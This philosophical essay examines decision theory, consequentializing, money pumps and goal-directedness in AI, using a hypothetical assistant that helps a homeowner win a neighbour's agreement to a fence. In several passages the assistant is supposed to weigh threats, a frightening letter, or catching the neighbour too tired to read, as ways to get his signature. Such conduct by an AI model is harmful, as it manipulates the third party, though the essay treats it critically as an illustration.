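Critics have concentrated on the goal of approval. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the choices of objective, training data and method for combining rankings each build a view of what deliberation is for into the machine. For example, suppose five people would rate one statement 7, 7, 7, 2 and 2 out of 7, and would all rate another 5. Both statements average 5, but a majority prefers the first, while a rule that protects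 the least satisfied person selects the second. The same survey reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never proposed organising deliberation around reaching consensus. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation.

The training goal, a high approval rating, is an external end because it can be described without saying why people approve. Suppose the homeowner and her neighbour both endorse the statement "The boundary should suit both households." They may have worked out what would suit each other, or the statement may be vague enough for each to imagine a different fence. Their ratings would be the same either way. Participants judged the machine's statements clear and informative, which is some evidence against vagueness, but they are the same people whose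 approval the system was designed to win.

In an interview reproduced in *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the "Habermas machine"* (2024), Tessler says that the model learned to find overlap between people's ideas and "was not trained to be persuasive". That answers a charge of deliberate manipulation. But participants' views did change, and the experiments do not settle how far reasons changed them. A participant may have found a good argument in the statement, or may have wanted to side with what looked like the group's opinion. Participants exchange written opinions and critiques through the machine instead of arguing with one another, so nobody has to defend a claim against another person's challenge. The machine also does not supply facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as a tool for people who are already informed.

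*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defends such systems by arguing that their statements are only proposals, which people can criticise, revise or reject. If a citizens' assembly debates a statement before adopting it, its agreement depends on that debate, and the system has only drafted the text, as a clerk drafts a motion. But it matters much more that the system chose the statement to win approval if officials treat the ratings themselves as the public's consent. Habermas's argument suggests investigating the difference by telling participants how the system chose the statement and asking whether they still endorse it, and why.

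## Whether a utility function can include the means in the outcome

Someone who treats every means as a cause can still accept that a signature given out of fear is not an agreement. They can define the outcome as "agreement reached without threats", give it a high utility, and have the assistant maximise expected utility as before. This is redescription, which writes the means into the description of the outcome so that a utility function can depend on them.

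Suppose a threat is certain to get the neighbour's signature, while an honest explanation has a 60 per cent chance. If a signed form is worth 10 and an unsigned one is worth 0, the threat has an expected utility of 10 and the explanation 6. Suppose instead that the signed form counts as two outcomes, worth 10 if the neighbour signed because he liked the plan and −5 if he signed out of fear. The explanation still has an expected utility of 6, but the threat now has −5. The assistant follows the same rule in both calculations and gets a different answer because the second distinguishes outcomes by why the neighbour signed.

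### Outcomes that include how they came about

The economist Amartya Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may care about the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. He calls the final result alone a culmination outcome, and the result together with the process a comprehensive outcome. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party spots the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host led her to it, but she does not want to grab it. Suppose the comfortable chair is worth 10 to her if the host seats her there and 3 if she takes it herself, and an ordinary chair is worth 6. If she has to choose for herself, she takes the ordinary chair. This maximises her utility over comprehensive outcomes, though an observer who recorded only who sat where might think she had chosen against her own preferences.

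Moral philosophers have applied the same idea to whole theories. According to act-consequentialism, an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. To "consequentialize" a rival theory is to rank outcomes so that act-consequentialism approves exactly the same acts as that theory. Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which is to take the features of an act that are relevant under the theory and "build them into the consequences". If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that philosophers now usually take an act's outcome to include everything that would be the case if someone performed it, not only what the act causes. Douglas Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) argues that the recipe works for any plausible theory.

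Philosophers have different reasons for using the recipe. Portmore finds something compelling in act-consequentialism and wants to keep it without accepting the conclusions that put people off utilitarianism. Dreier thinks a theory and its consequentialist version differ only as a temperature in Celsius differs from the same temperature in Fahrenheit. Seth Lazar wants to use it to apply decision theory to moral rules when people do not know exactly what their acts will lead to.

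That might be useful in the fence example, because a rule against threats gives little guidance about a letter that may or may not frighten the neighbour. Suppose a letter mentioning the homeowner's lawyer has a 90 per cent chance of persuading the neighbour and a 10 per cent chance of scaring him into signing. With the utilities above, the letter is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5, more than the 6 for a plain explanation. If a frightened signature is instead worth −50, the letter is worth only 4. The two methods are equally good when a frightened signature is worth −30.

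An absolute prohibition is harder to put into numbers. Dreier suggested giving the forbidden act a "lexically prior" weight, so that nothing else can outweigh it, just as no later letter can move "baby" ahead of "azure" in a dictionary. No ordinary number can do this if probabilities can be arbitrarily small. An assistant that gave threats this weight would always choose the method least likely to frighten the neighbour, even if that meant never asking him about the fence.

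Brown denies that the recipe works for every theory. He takes consequentialism to require a single ranking of possible worlds, on which an act is right if and only if it leads to one of the best worlds available. A finite list ranked from best to worst always has something at the top, so no such ranking fits a theory that allows moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. A single ranking also fails to fit a theory that requires people only to do nearly as well as they can. In Brown's example, an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative. When the options produce 120, 100 and 80, the threshold is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. When they produce 100, 80 and 60, the threshold is 80, so 100 and 80 are both right. A single ranking would have to place the world with 100 above the world with 80 to match the first verdict, and level with it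 to match the second.

One could redescribe the worlds again to distinguish "80 when 120 was available" from "80 when the most available was 100". But if every outcome lists the options the agent turned down, no outcome appears in two different choices, so no two choices can conflict.

### Tossing a coin for a kidney

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described a kind of case in which a reasonable preference seems to conflict with expected utility theory. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equally strong claims to it. The doctor does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either outright, because the toss gives both a chance.

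| Act | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann has the kidney: 10 | Ann has the kidney: 10 | 10 |
| Give it to Bob | Bob has the kidney: 10 | Bob has the kidney: 10 | 10 |
| Toss for it | Ann has the kidney: 10 | Bob has the kidney: 10 | 10 |

If the outcomes record only who has the kidney, no choice of utilities can make the toss better than both of the other acts. The toss's expected utility is the average of theirs, and the average of two numbers is never greater than the larger of them.

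Preferring the toss conflicts with the independence axiom, one of the conditions that preferences must meet to fit an expected utility calculation. The axiom requires someone who is indifferent between two outcomes to remain indifferent when one replaces the other as a prize in a lottery and nothing else in the lottery changes. Giving the kidney to Ann is like a lottery in which Ann wins on both heads and tails. Replacing Ann with Bob on tails turns this lottery into the toss. If the doctor is indifferent between Ann and Bob receiving the kidney, the axiom therefore doesn't allow the doctor to prefer the toss to giving it to Ann. Diamond took this as a reason to reject the axiom for social decisions.

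The doctor can keep both the axiom and her preference if she redescribes the outcomes to include whether there was a toss. Suppose a patient's receiving the kidney is worth 12 after a fair toss and 10 without one. The toss then has an expected utility of ½ × 12 + ½ × 12 = 12, and is the best of the three acts. The axiom still holds, but it no longer applies to this comparison, because tossing and giving the kidney straight to Ann now have different outcomes even when the coin lands heads.

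The new description also explains why one toss is enough. The economist Mark Machina tells a story about a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. The child who loses points out that she preferred tossing to giving the treat to his sister, and asks her to toss again. If outcomes recorded only who had the treat, she would have the same reason to toss again as she had the first time. But once there has been a fair toss, giving the treat to the winner is worth 12, and another toss is worth at most 12. (Machina himself told the story to defend people who violate the axiom, arguing that a risk someone has already borne can still matter.)

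If fairness is part of the outcome, the doctor can also weigh it against other things. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, considers a choice between saving one person and saving five. He thinks tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose, but that one should save the five without tossing, because the greater good overrides fairness. If each life is worth 10 and the fairness of a toss is worth 2, saving the five is worth 50 and tossing is worth ½ × 50 + ½ × 10 + 2 = 32. Tossing would be better only if its fairness were worth more than 20.

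### Acts that nobody could perform

In Savage's theory, the number 12 comes from the doctor's preferences among acts. These acts include a constant act for every consequence, which has that consequence in every state of the world. To find what a consequence is worth, one can compare getting it for certain with a bet between something better and something worse. Suppose the best consequence is worth 20 and the worst 0. If the doctor is indifferent between "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" for certain and a bet with a 60 per cent chance of the best consequence and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, then Ann's getting the kidney after a fair toss is worth 12.

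But nothing could guarantee that Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss. If she gets it whether the coin lands heads or tails, the toss isn't fair. The constant act must also have the same consequence in a state where the coin has rolled down a drain, so Ann would receive the kidney after a fair toss even though nobody tossed the coin. The original outcomes did not have this problem, since the doctor could give Ann the kidney whatever happened to the coin.

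Broome discusses the difficulty in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Savage assumes that people have preferences over every way of matching consequences to states. Broome calls this the rectangular field assumption, because every possible entry in the table has to be available. The more a consequence includes about its own history, the more of these combinations are impossible. People can perhaps still have preferences about impossible combinations, but they could never reveal those preferences by choosing.

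The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that does not need these combinations. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, such as "the doctor tosses the coin" and "Ann gets the kidney". The desirability of a proposition X is an average over the different ways in which it could be true:

Des(X) = Σ P(Y | X) × Des(X and Y),

where the propositions Y cover all the possibilities without overlapping, and P(Y | X) is the probability of Y given X. If X is "the doctor tosses the coin", the possibilities are that Ann gets the kidney and that Bob does, each with probability one half, so the desirability of tossing is 12. The combination "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss, and nobody tosses anything" is a contradiction. It has probability zero, and Jeffrey's theory does not require anyone to rank it.

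The same formula works when the doctor has not yet decided whether to toss the coin. If there is a 30 per cent chance that she will, and one of the patients will get the kidney either way, the desirability of "one of them gets the kidney" is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 10 = 10.6.

Jeffrey's theory has two drawbacks of its own. A person's preferences usually fit more than one combination of probabilities and desirabilities, and the probabilities are unique only if desirability has no upper or lower limit. Also, because the formula uses the probability of Y given X, the value it assigns to an act depends partly on what the act would be evidence for, while many decision theorists think only what the act would cause should count. But neither drawback comes from including the means in the outcome, so someone who wants to redescribe outcomes can do so in Jeffrey's theory without imagining tosses that never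 took place.

### Whether all behaviour maximises something

If any difference may enter the description of an outcome, every agent maximises some utility function, whatever it does. Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, made this argument in 2018 about utility functions on whole histories. Imagine an assistant that answers every message by typing the letter *q*. Give a utility of 1 to each history in which it only ever typed *q*, and 0 to all the others. The assistant maximises this function perfectly. The same construction works for any policy π:

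*u*(*h*) = 1 if every action in the history *h* is one that π would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise.

Following π gives an expected utility of 1, and no policy can do better.

Knowing only that an agent maximises some function of its history doesn't help anyone predict what it will do, but a particular function can rule out many actions. For example, an assistant that assigns a utility of 10 to a willing signature and −5 to a frightened one will not threaten the neighbour if it could do nothing instead. Shah's argument is therefore a problem for the general claim that agents maximise utility over histories, but not for a claim that specifies the utilities in advance.

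Broome had raised a similar worry about transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular. If we distinguish staying at home after turning down Rome from staying at home after turning down mountaineering, the circularity disappears. From best to worst, his ranking is staying at home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering.

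If a theorist may always treat one outcome as two, nobody's preferences can ever violate transitivity. Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Cowardice may be such a difference. But if Maurice's preferences were cyclic because he liked Rome only when a travel agent mentioned it second, the order of mention would not justify treating "Rome" as two outcomes.

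This answer requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, and many decision theorists, following David Hume, hoped to avoid such judgements. On what Broome calls the moderate Humean view, any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. Broome argues that this view is unstable because we must decide which differences between outcomes matter before we can tell whether preferences are coherent. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* replies that decision theory presupposes a description of the problem that captures everything relevant to the agent. If Maurice cares about cowardice, a description of his problem that leaves it out is a bad one, whether or not he ought to care.

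That reply protects the Humean view, but an observer still needs a way to find out what is relevant to Maurice. One way is to look at his other choices. If he minds being a coward, he should also be reluctant to back out of a frightening speech. Similarly, a doctor who values fairness should be just as willing to draw straws as to toss a coin, and should refuse to use a coin she knows is two-headed. If she would happily use the two-headed coin as long as Bob never found out, she probably wants to avoid complaints. A redescription can turn out to be wrong only if the theorist keeps it fixed from one choice to the next, rather than inventing a new one each time.

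Differences in means often pass either test. Most people would accept that it is reasonable to care whether a neighbour agreed or gave in, and someone who cares will show it in her dealings with other people too. But an expected utility calculation cannot determine which differences should count, because it starts from a list of outcomes that somebody has already decided to distinguish.

### Lying once to prevent five lies

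Writing honesty into the outcome can also lead an agent to be dishonest. Suppose each lie has a value of −10, whoever tells it. An agent that can prevent five lies by telling one will tell it, because −10 is better than −50. Robert Nozick called the same approach to rights, minimising the total number of violations, a "utilitarianism of rights". He contrasted it with the view that rights are side constraints, which forbid a person to violate a right even when doing so would prevent more violations by others.

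Giving an agent an end that excludes a means does not solve the problem. Suppose the homeowner now wants six neighbours to agree to a shared fence, and one of them is spreading a false rumour about it. If she threatens him, she will not have his agreement, but the rumour may stop, and the other five may then consider the plan properly and genuinely agree to it. A threat cannot produce an agreement with the person threatened, but that does not rule out threats as a means to agreements with other people.

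The usual solution is to rank outcomes differently for each agent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. A bystander's only good reason to prefer either outcome is the number of broken promises, so he should prefer that Abe break his. But Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should prefer the outcome in which he keeps his word and the other two break theirs.

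An agent might assign a utility of −10 to each lie it tells and −1 to each lie someone else tells. It will then refuse to lie to prevent five lies by others, since −5 is better than −10, but it will lie to prevent eleven. To refuse no matter how many lies it could prevent, it has to give other people's lies no weight, or give its own a priority that no ordinary number can represent.

The agent's own future lies cause a further problem. Suppose a man lies when he is drunk, and will tell five lies at a party tomorrow unless he gets out of it by lying to his friend today. If each of his lies counts −10, he should lie to his friend. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Consequentialism* uses the example of killing to conclude that the ranking of outcomes has to depend on the time as well as the agent, since an agent is not supposed to kill now even to prevent himself from killing later.

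If only today's lies count, the man will not lie to his friend, but he will also have no reason to avoid the party by honest means, such as admitting that he drinks too much. He could give each future lie a smaller weight, say −1. If the embarrassment of the admission has a utility of −2, he will make it, because the party has a utility of −5 and a lie today has a utility of −10. But if lying today would prevent enough future lies, he would again lie.

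A utility function tied to the present can also lead a person to make plans that he later abandons. Suppose that on Monday someone offers the man money worth 5 to him if he agrees to tell a lie on Tuesday. On Monday, Tuesday's lie counts only −1, so he accepts. On Tuesday it counts −10, so he would rather give the money back than tell the lie, even though his method of weighting lies has not changed.

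Brown concludes that agent-relative theories are better understood as giving each person something different to maximise, because they do not fit the idea of a single good that everyone ought to maximise. This does not trouble decision theorists, who expect people to have different utility functions. But one person whose utility function changes with the date is harder to describe as pursuing a single end over time. Someone who simply refuses to lie avoids this difficulty. He can apply the same rule on Monday and on Tuesday, because the rule is about what he does and not about how many lies the world contains.

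### Fitting a choice and explaining it

Even a utility function that fits all of a person's choices may not be what she reasons with. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, by S. A. Schroeder, treats whether we should consequentialize a theory as more important than whether we can. To illustrate the difference, Brown imagines that you hire someone to paint your red house blue, and he builds an exact blue copy beside it. You now have a blue house, but the original is still red. Similarly, a consequentialist theory may give all the same verdicts as your own and still be a different theory. Brown avoids this problem on the consequentializer's behalf by defining "the good" as whatever ought to be maximised, and treating consequentialism as a claim about which acts are right that leaves open why they are right.

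W. D. Ross argued that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because it is wrong to break a promise, so their badness cannot explain why breaking one is wrong. Portmore and others who believe the consequentialist theories they construct reply that reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring outcomes.

Christopher Howard describes a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He thinks you should refuse because of the value of the person you would be killing. He says a consequentialist has to appeal instead to your self-indulgent preference for keeping your own hands clean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that both the person's value and your preference may be involved. You owe the stranger respect, so you ought to prefer not to kill him, and that may be why killing him is wrong. This is consistent, but the respect you owe him seems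 to provide the explanation, and someone who already accepts that she owes it may not need a ranking of outcomes to see why she should refuse.

One can also translate theories in other directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that utilitarianism becomes a Kantian theory if we add the assumption that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. Hardly anyone would conclude that utilitarians act out of respect for humanity. It is equally hasty to conclude that a homeowner who refuses to threaten her neighbour does so to maximise a utility function, just because one fits her refusal.

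In the chapter *The Problem of Moral Justification*, the philosopher Adrian Piper discusses an argument for donating to end famine. Showing someone that a donation would help gives her a reason to donate if she already cares about ending famine, but someone who does not care may not even recognise this as an argument. A theorist can restrict the argument to people with suitable ends, but Piper suggests that the instrumental model may then do nothing to justify the donation. In the fence example, the calculation that gave threats a value of −5 did no more to justify refusing to threaten, because it ruled threats out only after whoever wrote the table had decided that they were bad.

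The homeowner will need the reasons behind the table when something happens that the table does not cover. Suppose the assistant proposes to visit the neighbour right after his night shift, when he will be too tired to read the plan and will sign anything. Nobody would be threatening or lying to him. The homeowner can see what is wrong with this idea if she understands that an agreement requires the neighbour to consider the plan. The entries "liked the plan: 10" and "signed out of fear: −5" do not cover this case, so she would have to add another, and she needs the same understanding to choose its number.

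Once she has chosen it, she can use the utility function to compare a letter with a visit, or to decide how much risk of frightening the neighbour to accept. Redescription preserves that much of the external view. But, as with winning at golf, a full description of her end still includes the means, whatever utility she assigns to it.

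## Whether a goal-directed agent must be modelled as instrumentally rational

An observer can fit a utility function to the homeowner's choices even if she never reasons with it. So it matters what "must" means in the claim that anything with goals must be instrumentally rational. The claim could be about how observers ascribe ends, what it is to will an end, which preferences leave an agent open to exploitation, or how the agent works internally.

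| Claim | Content | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive | We cannot ascribe an end to something that never takes means to it | An end that goes with no tendency to pursue it |
| Constitutive | Willing an end includes willing the means | Someone who fully wills an end with no commitment to the means |
| Representational | An agent can be exploited if its preferences do not fit an expected utility calculation | An agent of this kind that nobody can exploit |
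| Mechanistic | A goal-directed system works by searching over plans | A goal-directed system that does not search |

A noughts-and-crosses program that looks up every move in a stored table shows that some of these claims can be true of an agent while others are false. It never loses, so an observer can predict it well by supposing that it is trying to win. Its choices fit a utility function that ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. But the program does no searching while it plays, because whoever compiled the table has already done it, and it would be strange to say that the program has committed itself to winning.

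### Ascribing an end

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can make sense of what people believe and want only by assuming that they are largely rational. If the neighbour says he wants a hedge but never asks what one costs and turns down free plants, we begin to doubt that he wants one. An observer who predicts behaviour in Dennett's way makes a similar assumption, working out what the system ought to do given its goals and beliefs and expecting it to do that.

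Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, comes close to agreeing about very simple ends. If he does not reach for the glass on his desk, it is hard to believe that his end is to drink from it now. But he thinks the failure to reach shows that he lacks this end only if he also feels no conflict about it, such as wondering why he isn't reaching. Most ends involve many attitudes, dispositions and actions over a long period, and an agent can lack some of these and still have the end.

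Raz's *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), a reply to his critics, gives examples of people who have an end but are not yet taking the means to it. A man may intend to retire to the seaside in 20 years, do nothing about it, and give up the idea after ten, without ever having been irrational. A smoker who believes that the only way to stop is to stop at once may still be working up the courage to do it. It seems right to ascribe the end to both, because each would take the means when he thought the time had come. The interpretive claim is therefore plausible only if it concerns what someone is disposed to do rather than what he is already doing.

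Sergio Tenenbaum bases his theory of instrumental rationality on the intentional pursuit of an end rather than on intentions. Brunero (2023), in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, objects that this leaves out a swimmer who has decided to enter tomorrow's race and knows that she must register, but does not intend to. With registration about to close, she is already being irrational, although she has done nothing yet to pursue the race. Tenenbaum can reply that actions have gaps, as when someone baking a cake stops to check on the cat, and that a gap may come at the start. But if the swimmer never does anything towards the race, there is no action for the gap to belong to. We ascribe the end to her because of what she decided, and we would have much less evidence for ascribing an end to an animal that cannot tell us its decisions.

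Researchers who measure goal-directedness in AI systems mostly start from behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues score the mouse by how well an observer can predict its moves by supposing that it wants cheese. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* instead measures whether a policy is close to optimal for many simple goals. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) estimate from smaller tasks how well a language model could do a larger one, then compare this with how well it does. A model that could have built a tower of ten blocks but builds one of seven does not fully use its ability. Most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed in this sense. Newer models may do better, but the method allows for a system that pursues a goal while neglecting some of the means it has, and such a system should not be modelled as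 always taking them.

The mouse example illustrates Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that these ascriptions depend on the observer's model. Suppose the cheese is on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and the mouse always goes to it. An observer whose model includes the cheese gives the mouse the maximum score. An observer whose model includes only left and right sees the same mouse go each way equally often, and finds no goal. The score also depends on what the mouse does, since a mouse that ignores the cheese will score zero under the model that includes it. The interpretive claim is thus a reasonable rule for ascribing ends, but an observer who follows it may learn little about what produced the behaviour.

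### Willing the means

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard argues that to will an end is to commit oneself to bringing it about, and so to taking the necessary means. This is a claim about the agent rather than the observer. She also insists that people must be able to fail to keep this commitment. If a person's end were whatever she was pursuing, she could never fail to pursue it, and a principle requiring her to pursue it could not guide her.

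Her later book *Self-Constitution* (2009) compares this standard with the standards for a house. A house is for shelter, so one with a leaking roof is a bad house, but still a house. Similarly, someone who wills an end and shrinks from the means still has the end, but falls short of a standard that comes with willing anything.

Philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe find the standard of instrumental rationality in the structure of action. Her *Intention* (1957) describes a man who moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside. If asked why he is taking a step, he answers by naming something larger that he is doing. On this view, an intentional action consists of steps ordered in this way, so leaving out a necessary step is a failure by the action's own standard. The steps can also be internal to the end, as when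 a pianist plays a measure because she is playing the sonata.

The standard is quite narrow. In Brunero's formulation, rationality requires that if you intend to do one thing, and believe you will do it only if you intend to do another, then you intend to do the other. This rules out a combination of attitudes, so the swimmer can comply either by deciding to register or by giving up the race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the belief has to be about intending. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may know that this will hurt, but she need not intend the pain. The tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain, but it will not come out unless she intends to use her instruments. The requirement also depends on timing, since a new doctoral student need not yet intend to submit the final paperwork if she can trust herself to do it in a few years.

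The standard also does not cover means that are merely sufficient. Brunero imagines a donor who can either mail a check or put cash in a box. If he intends to mail a check, he is not irrational for not intending to use the box. If he pays a courier more than the donation is worth to deliver the check, he still does not violate the standard. Something else must explain why paying that much is foolish, and expected utility theory is one candidate.

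If Korsgaard or Anscombe's followers are right, anyone who has ends is subject to this standard. That does not mean everyone meets it, and Korsgaard holds that it must be possible to fail. An observer who assumed that the swimmer always takes the necessary means would wrongly predict that she will register.

### Money pumps

Some arguments are meant to show that an agent must fit an expected utility calculation to avoid losing out by its own standards. Suppose the homeowner prefers a brick wall to a timber fence, a timber fence to a hedge, and a hedge to a brick wall. No utility function over these three outcomes fits her preferences, because it would have to assign brick a higher number than timber, timber a higher number than a hedge, and a hedge a higher number than brick.

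Suppose she has a contract for a brick wall and will always pay $10 to exchange what she has for something she prefers. A contractor who knows this makes her a series of offers.

| Offer | What she gives up | What she gets | Total she has paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brick wall | Hedge | $10 |
| 2 | Hedge | Timber fence | $20 |
| 3 | Timber fence | Brick wall | $30 |

She now has the contract she started with and $30 less, and the contractor can begin again. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

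This pump fails if she looks ahead. Suppose she knows that there will be at most three offers, and that refusing one ends the series. She would accept the third offer, so if she accepted the second, she would end up with a brick wall, having paid $30. She prefers to stop at the hedge, for which she has paid only $10. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) sets out more elaborate pumps that are meant to work even on agents who look ahead.

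Expected utility theory rules out circular preferences, but it also requires preferences to be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose the homeowner's preferences are no longer circular, but she cannot compare a brick wall with a hedge. If she were indifferent between them, a $10 surcharge on the wall would make her prefer the hedge, but she still has no preference after the surcharge. The contractor offers to exchange her wall for a hedge at no charge, then the hedge for the same wall with a $10 surcharge, and she accepts both offers. Neither exchange goes against her preferences, but she has paid $10 for the wall she started with.

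The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that she can avoid this without completing her preferences. She only has to follow the rule of never choosing anything she considers worse than an option she has already turned down. She has turned down the wall without a surcharge, so she refuses the wall with one and keeps the hedge. The contractor cannot lead her into that loss, even though she still has no preference between a wall and a hedge, and so no single utility function over walls, hedges and dollars captures her preferences.

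Thornley's larger objection is that the "coherence theorems" cited by writers on AI safety do not show what those writers often claim, which is that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will choose strategies that are worse than others available to it. The theorems they cite, such as Savage's and an earlier one by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, show only that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, a utility function will fit those preferences. The claim about bad strategies needs a separate argument that violating each axiom leads to losses, and Thornley thinks this argument fails for the completeness axiom.

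His rule requires the homeowner to remember what she turned down, and her choice between the hedge and the wall with a surcharge depends on that memory. A critic might recover a utility function by including the memory in the outcome, but one can do that for any behaviour, so it would not vindicate the theorems.

A money pump also works only on an agent that wants to keep its money, or something else it can lose in the same way. The argument therefore depends on the agent having an end and caring whether its choices serve it. It can show how such an agent should arrange its preferences, but not that every agent with goals must already have arranged them that way. Even the homeowner with circular preferences acts for ends, since she will call the builder to arrange a start date for whichever design she has at the moment.

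### Searching over plans

Another question is whether the agent actually compares possible courses of action. A conventional chess engine does this by examining a move, the possible replies and its own next moves, then choosing the move that leads to the best positions it has found. In other systems it is harder to tell. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network of the program Leela without its usual search procedure. In positions with a single best line of play, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy. Interfering with the network's representation of the squares involved in those later moves also had an unusually large effect on the move it chose.

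This is evidence of something like planning in one network playing one game. The stored table for noughts and crosses and model-free agents, which do not predict what their actions will cause, show that good play does not require planning. The mechanistic claim is therefore false of goal-directed systems in general. It may be true of a particular system, but finding out requires examining how that system works internally. Finding that a system plans would not settle how its means relate to its ends, since a program could search over ways to finish a melody as well as over routes to a shop.

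### Reasons without a special kind of rationality

Some philosophers deny that instrumental rationality is something distinct for a model to represent. Raz calls it a myth, although he accepts that people have reasons to take means. According to his "facilitative principle", when we have an undefeated reason to do something, we have reason to follow any one of the plans that would make it possible. A mother who cares only about her career still has a reason to feed her two-year-old, and therefore a reason to buy food, even if feeding him is not one of her ends. But adopting the goal of killing someone does not give a person a reason to buy poison.

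Yet if the murderer resolves to kill and then dithers until the shop has closed, something has gone wrong with him as an agent, even though the result is fortunate. Raz thinks the fault lies in how the murderer functions, not in any reason he has ignored. Raz adds that the same fault can affect people's choice of ends. A teacher who believes she ought to care about teaching well but doesn't may be showing weakness of will. Another teacher who does care, but never writes the comments she thinks her students need, may be showing it too, and Raz sees no special standard that applies only to her.

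The philosopher John Broome had hoped to explain the fault without giving the murderer a reason to buy poison. He suggested that people ought to avoid the combination of intending an end and not intending the necessary means. Raz objects that buying poison is one way to avoid the combination, so his suggestion would also give the murderer a reason to buy it. Broome replies that you have reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and you could do so by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself, but surely you have no reason at all to kill yourself. Raz suggests that there may be such a reason, but that it is far too weak to be worth mentioning.

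This answer seems to weaken Raz's treatment of the murderer. If we can have absurdly weak reasons that nobody would mention, perhaps the murderer has one too. Raz can reply that not being hungry has value and the murder has none. But then the difference lies in the value of the ends, and only someone who already agrees that reasons come from value will accept it.

This dispute matters less than one might expect for predicting or designing an agent. On Raz's account, Annabel should still buy food before the shop closes, and a capable agent will still notice that she has to. Raz rejects the idea that reasoning about means is a simpler and more basic faculty, to which reasoning about ends is a later addition. The idea is tempting because some animals pursue ends they cannot reason about, but he argues that humans can reflect even on whether and how to eat or find shelter.

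### Parts and preconditions

Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, tries to do without instrumental reasoning altogether. Sylvan uses "means" strictly, for something a person uses to bring about an end that she regards as worth promoting. Many things that philosophers call means do not fit this definition. When someone builds a toy house out of blocks for fun, laying each block is part of building the house, so she is already doing what she set out to do. Buying the blocks is a precondition for building the house rather than a means to it. Going to the park to fly a kite is also a precondition, because it only puts you in a position to fly the kite.

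Sylvan replaces means and ends with acting for the sake of values. Someone who values equality and liberty may intend to treat other people as democratic equals, and form narrower intentions for the sake of the same values. Sylvan argues that this avoids a kind of alienation. Eating each bite of a sandwich as a means to finishing it is joyless, whereas eating each bite as part of eating a good sandwich is enjoyable. Factory work done only for the wages is a more serious case. Sylvan thinks a person who sees no value in what she does except its later payoff is not being fully rational.

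The toy house example supports Sylvan's view because laying the blocks is internal to building with them. The factory example is less persuasive, because a woman who does dull work to pay for her daughter's schooling may find it alienating and still be doing what she has most reason to do. Sylvan could reply that the work has meaning because she does it for her daughter's sake. But the work helps her daughter only by bringing in money, so she would have a reason to take another job that paid more for the same effort.

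Sylvan also has an answer to this kind of comparison, taken from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai. He argues that working out which treatment is most effective is theoretical rather than practical reasoning, because a consultant with no say in the decision could do it just as well as the physician. Even if that label is right, an account of how the physician acts has to include the comparison, because a physician who could not make it, or who ignored the result, would treat patients badly.

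### Mathematicians without goals

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, by Peli Grietzer, starts from the bolder claim that rational people do not have goals. Instead, they align their actions with practices, which Grietzer defines as networks of actions, dispositions, standards and resources that develop and sustain themselves. The main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao lists many qualities, such as elegance, rigour and strong theorems, and observes that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds. The best work belongs to a larger story, and mathematicians can sometimes sense that a result is "on to something" before they can say what.

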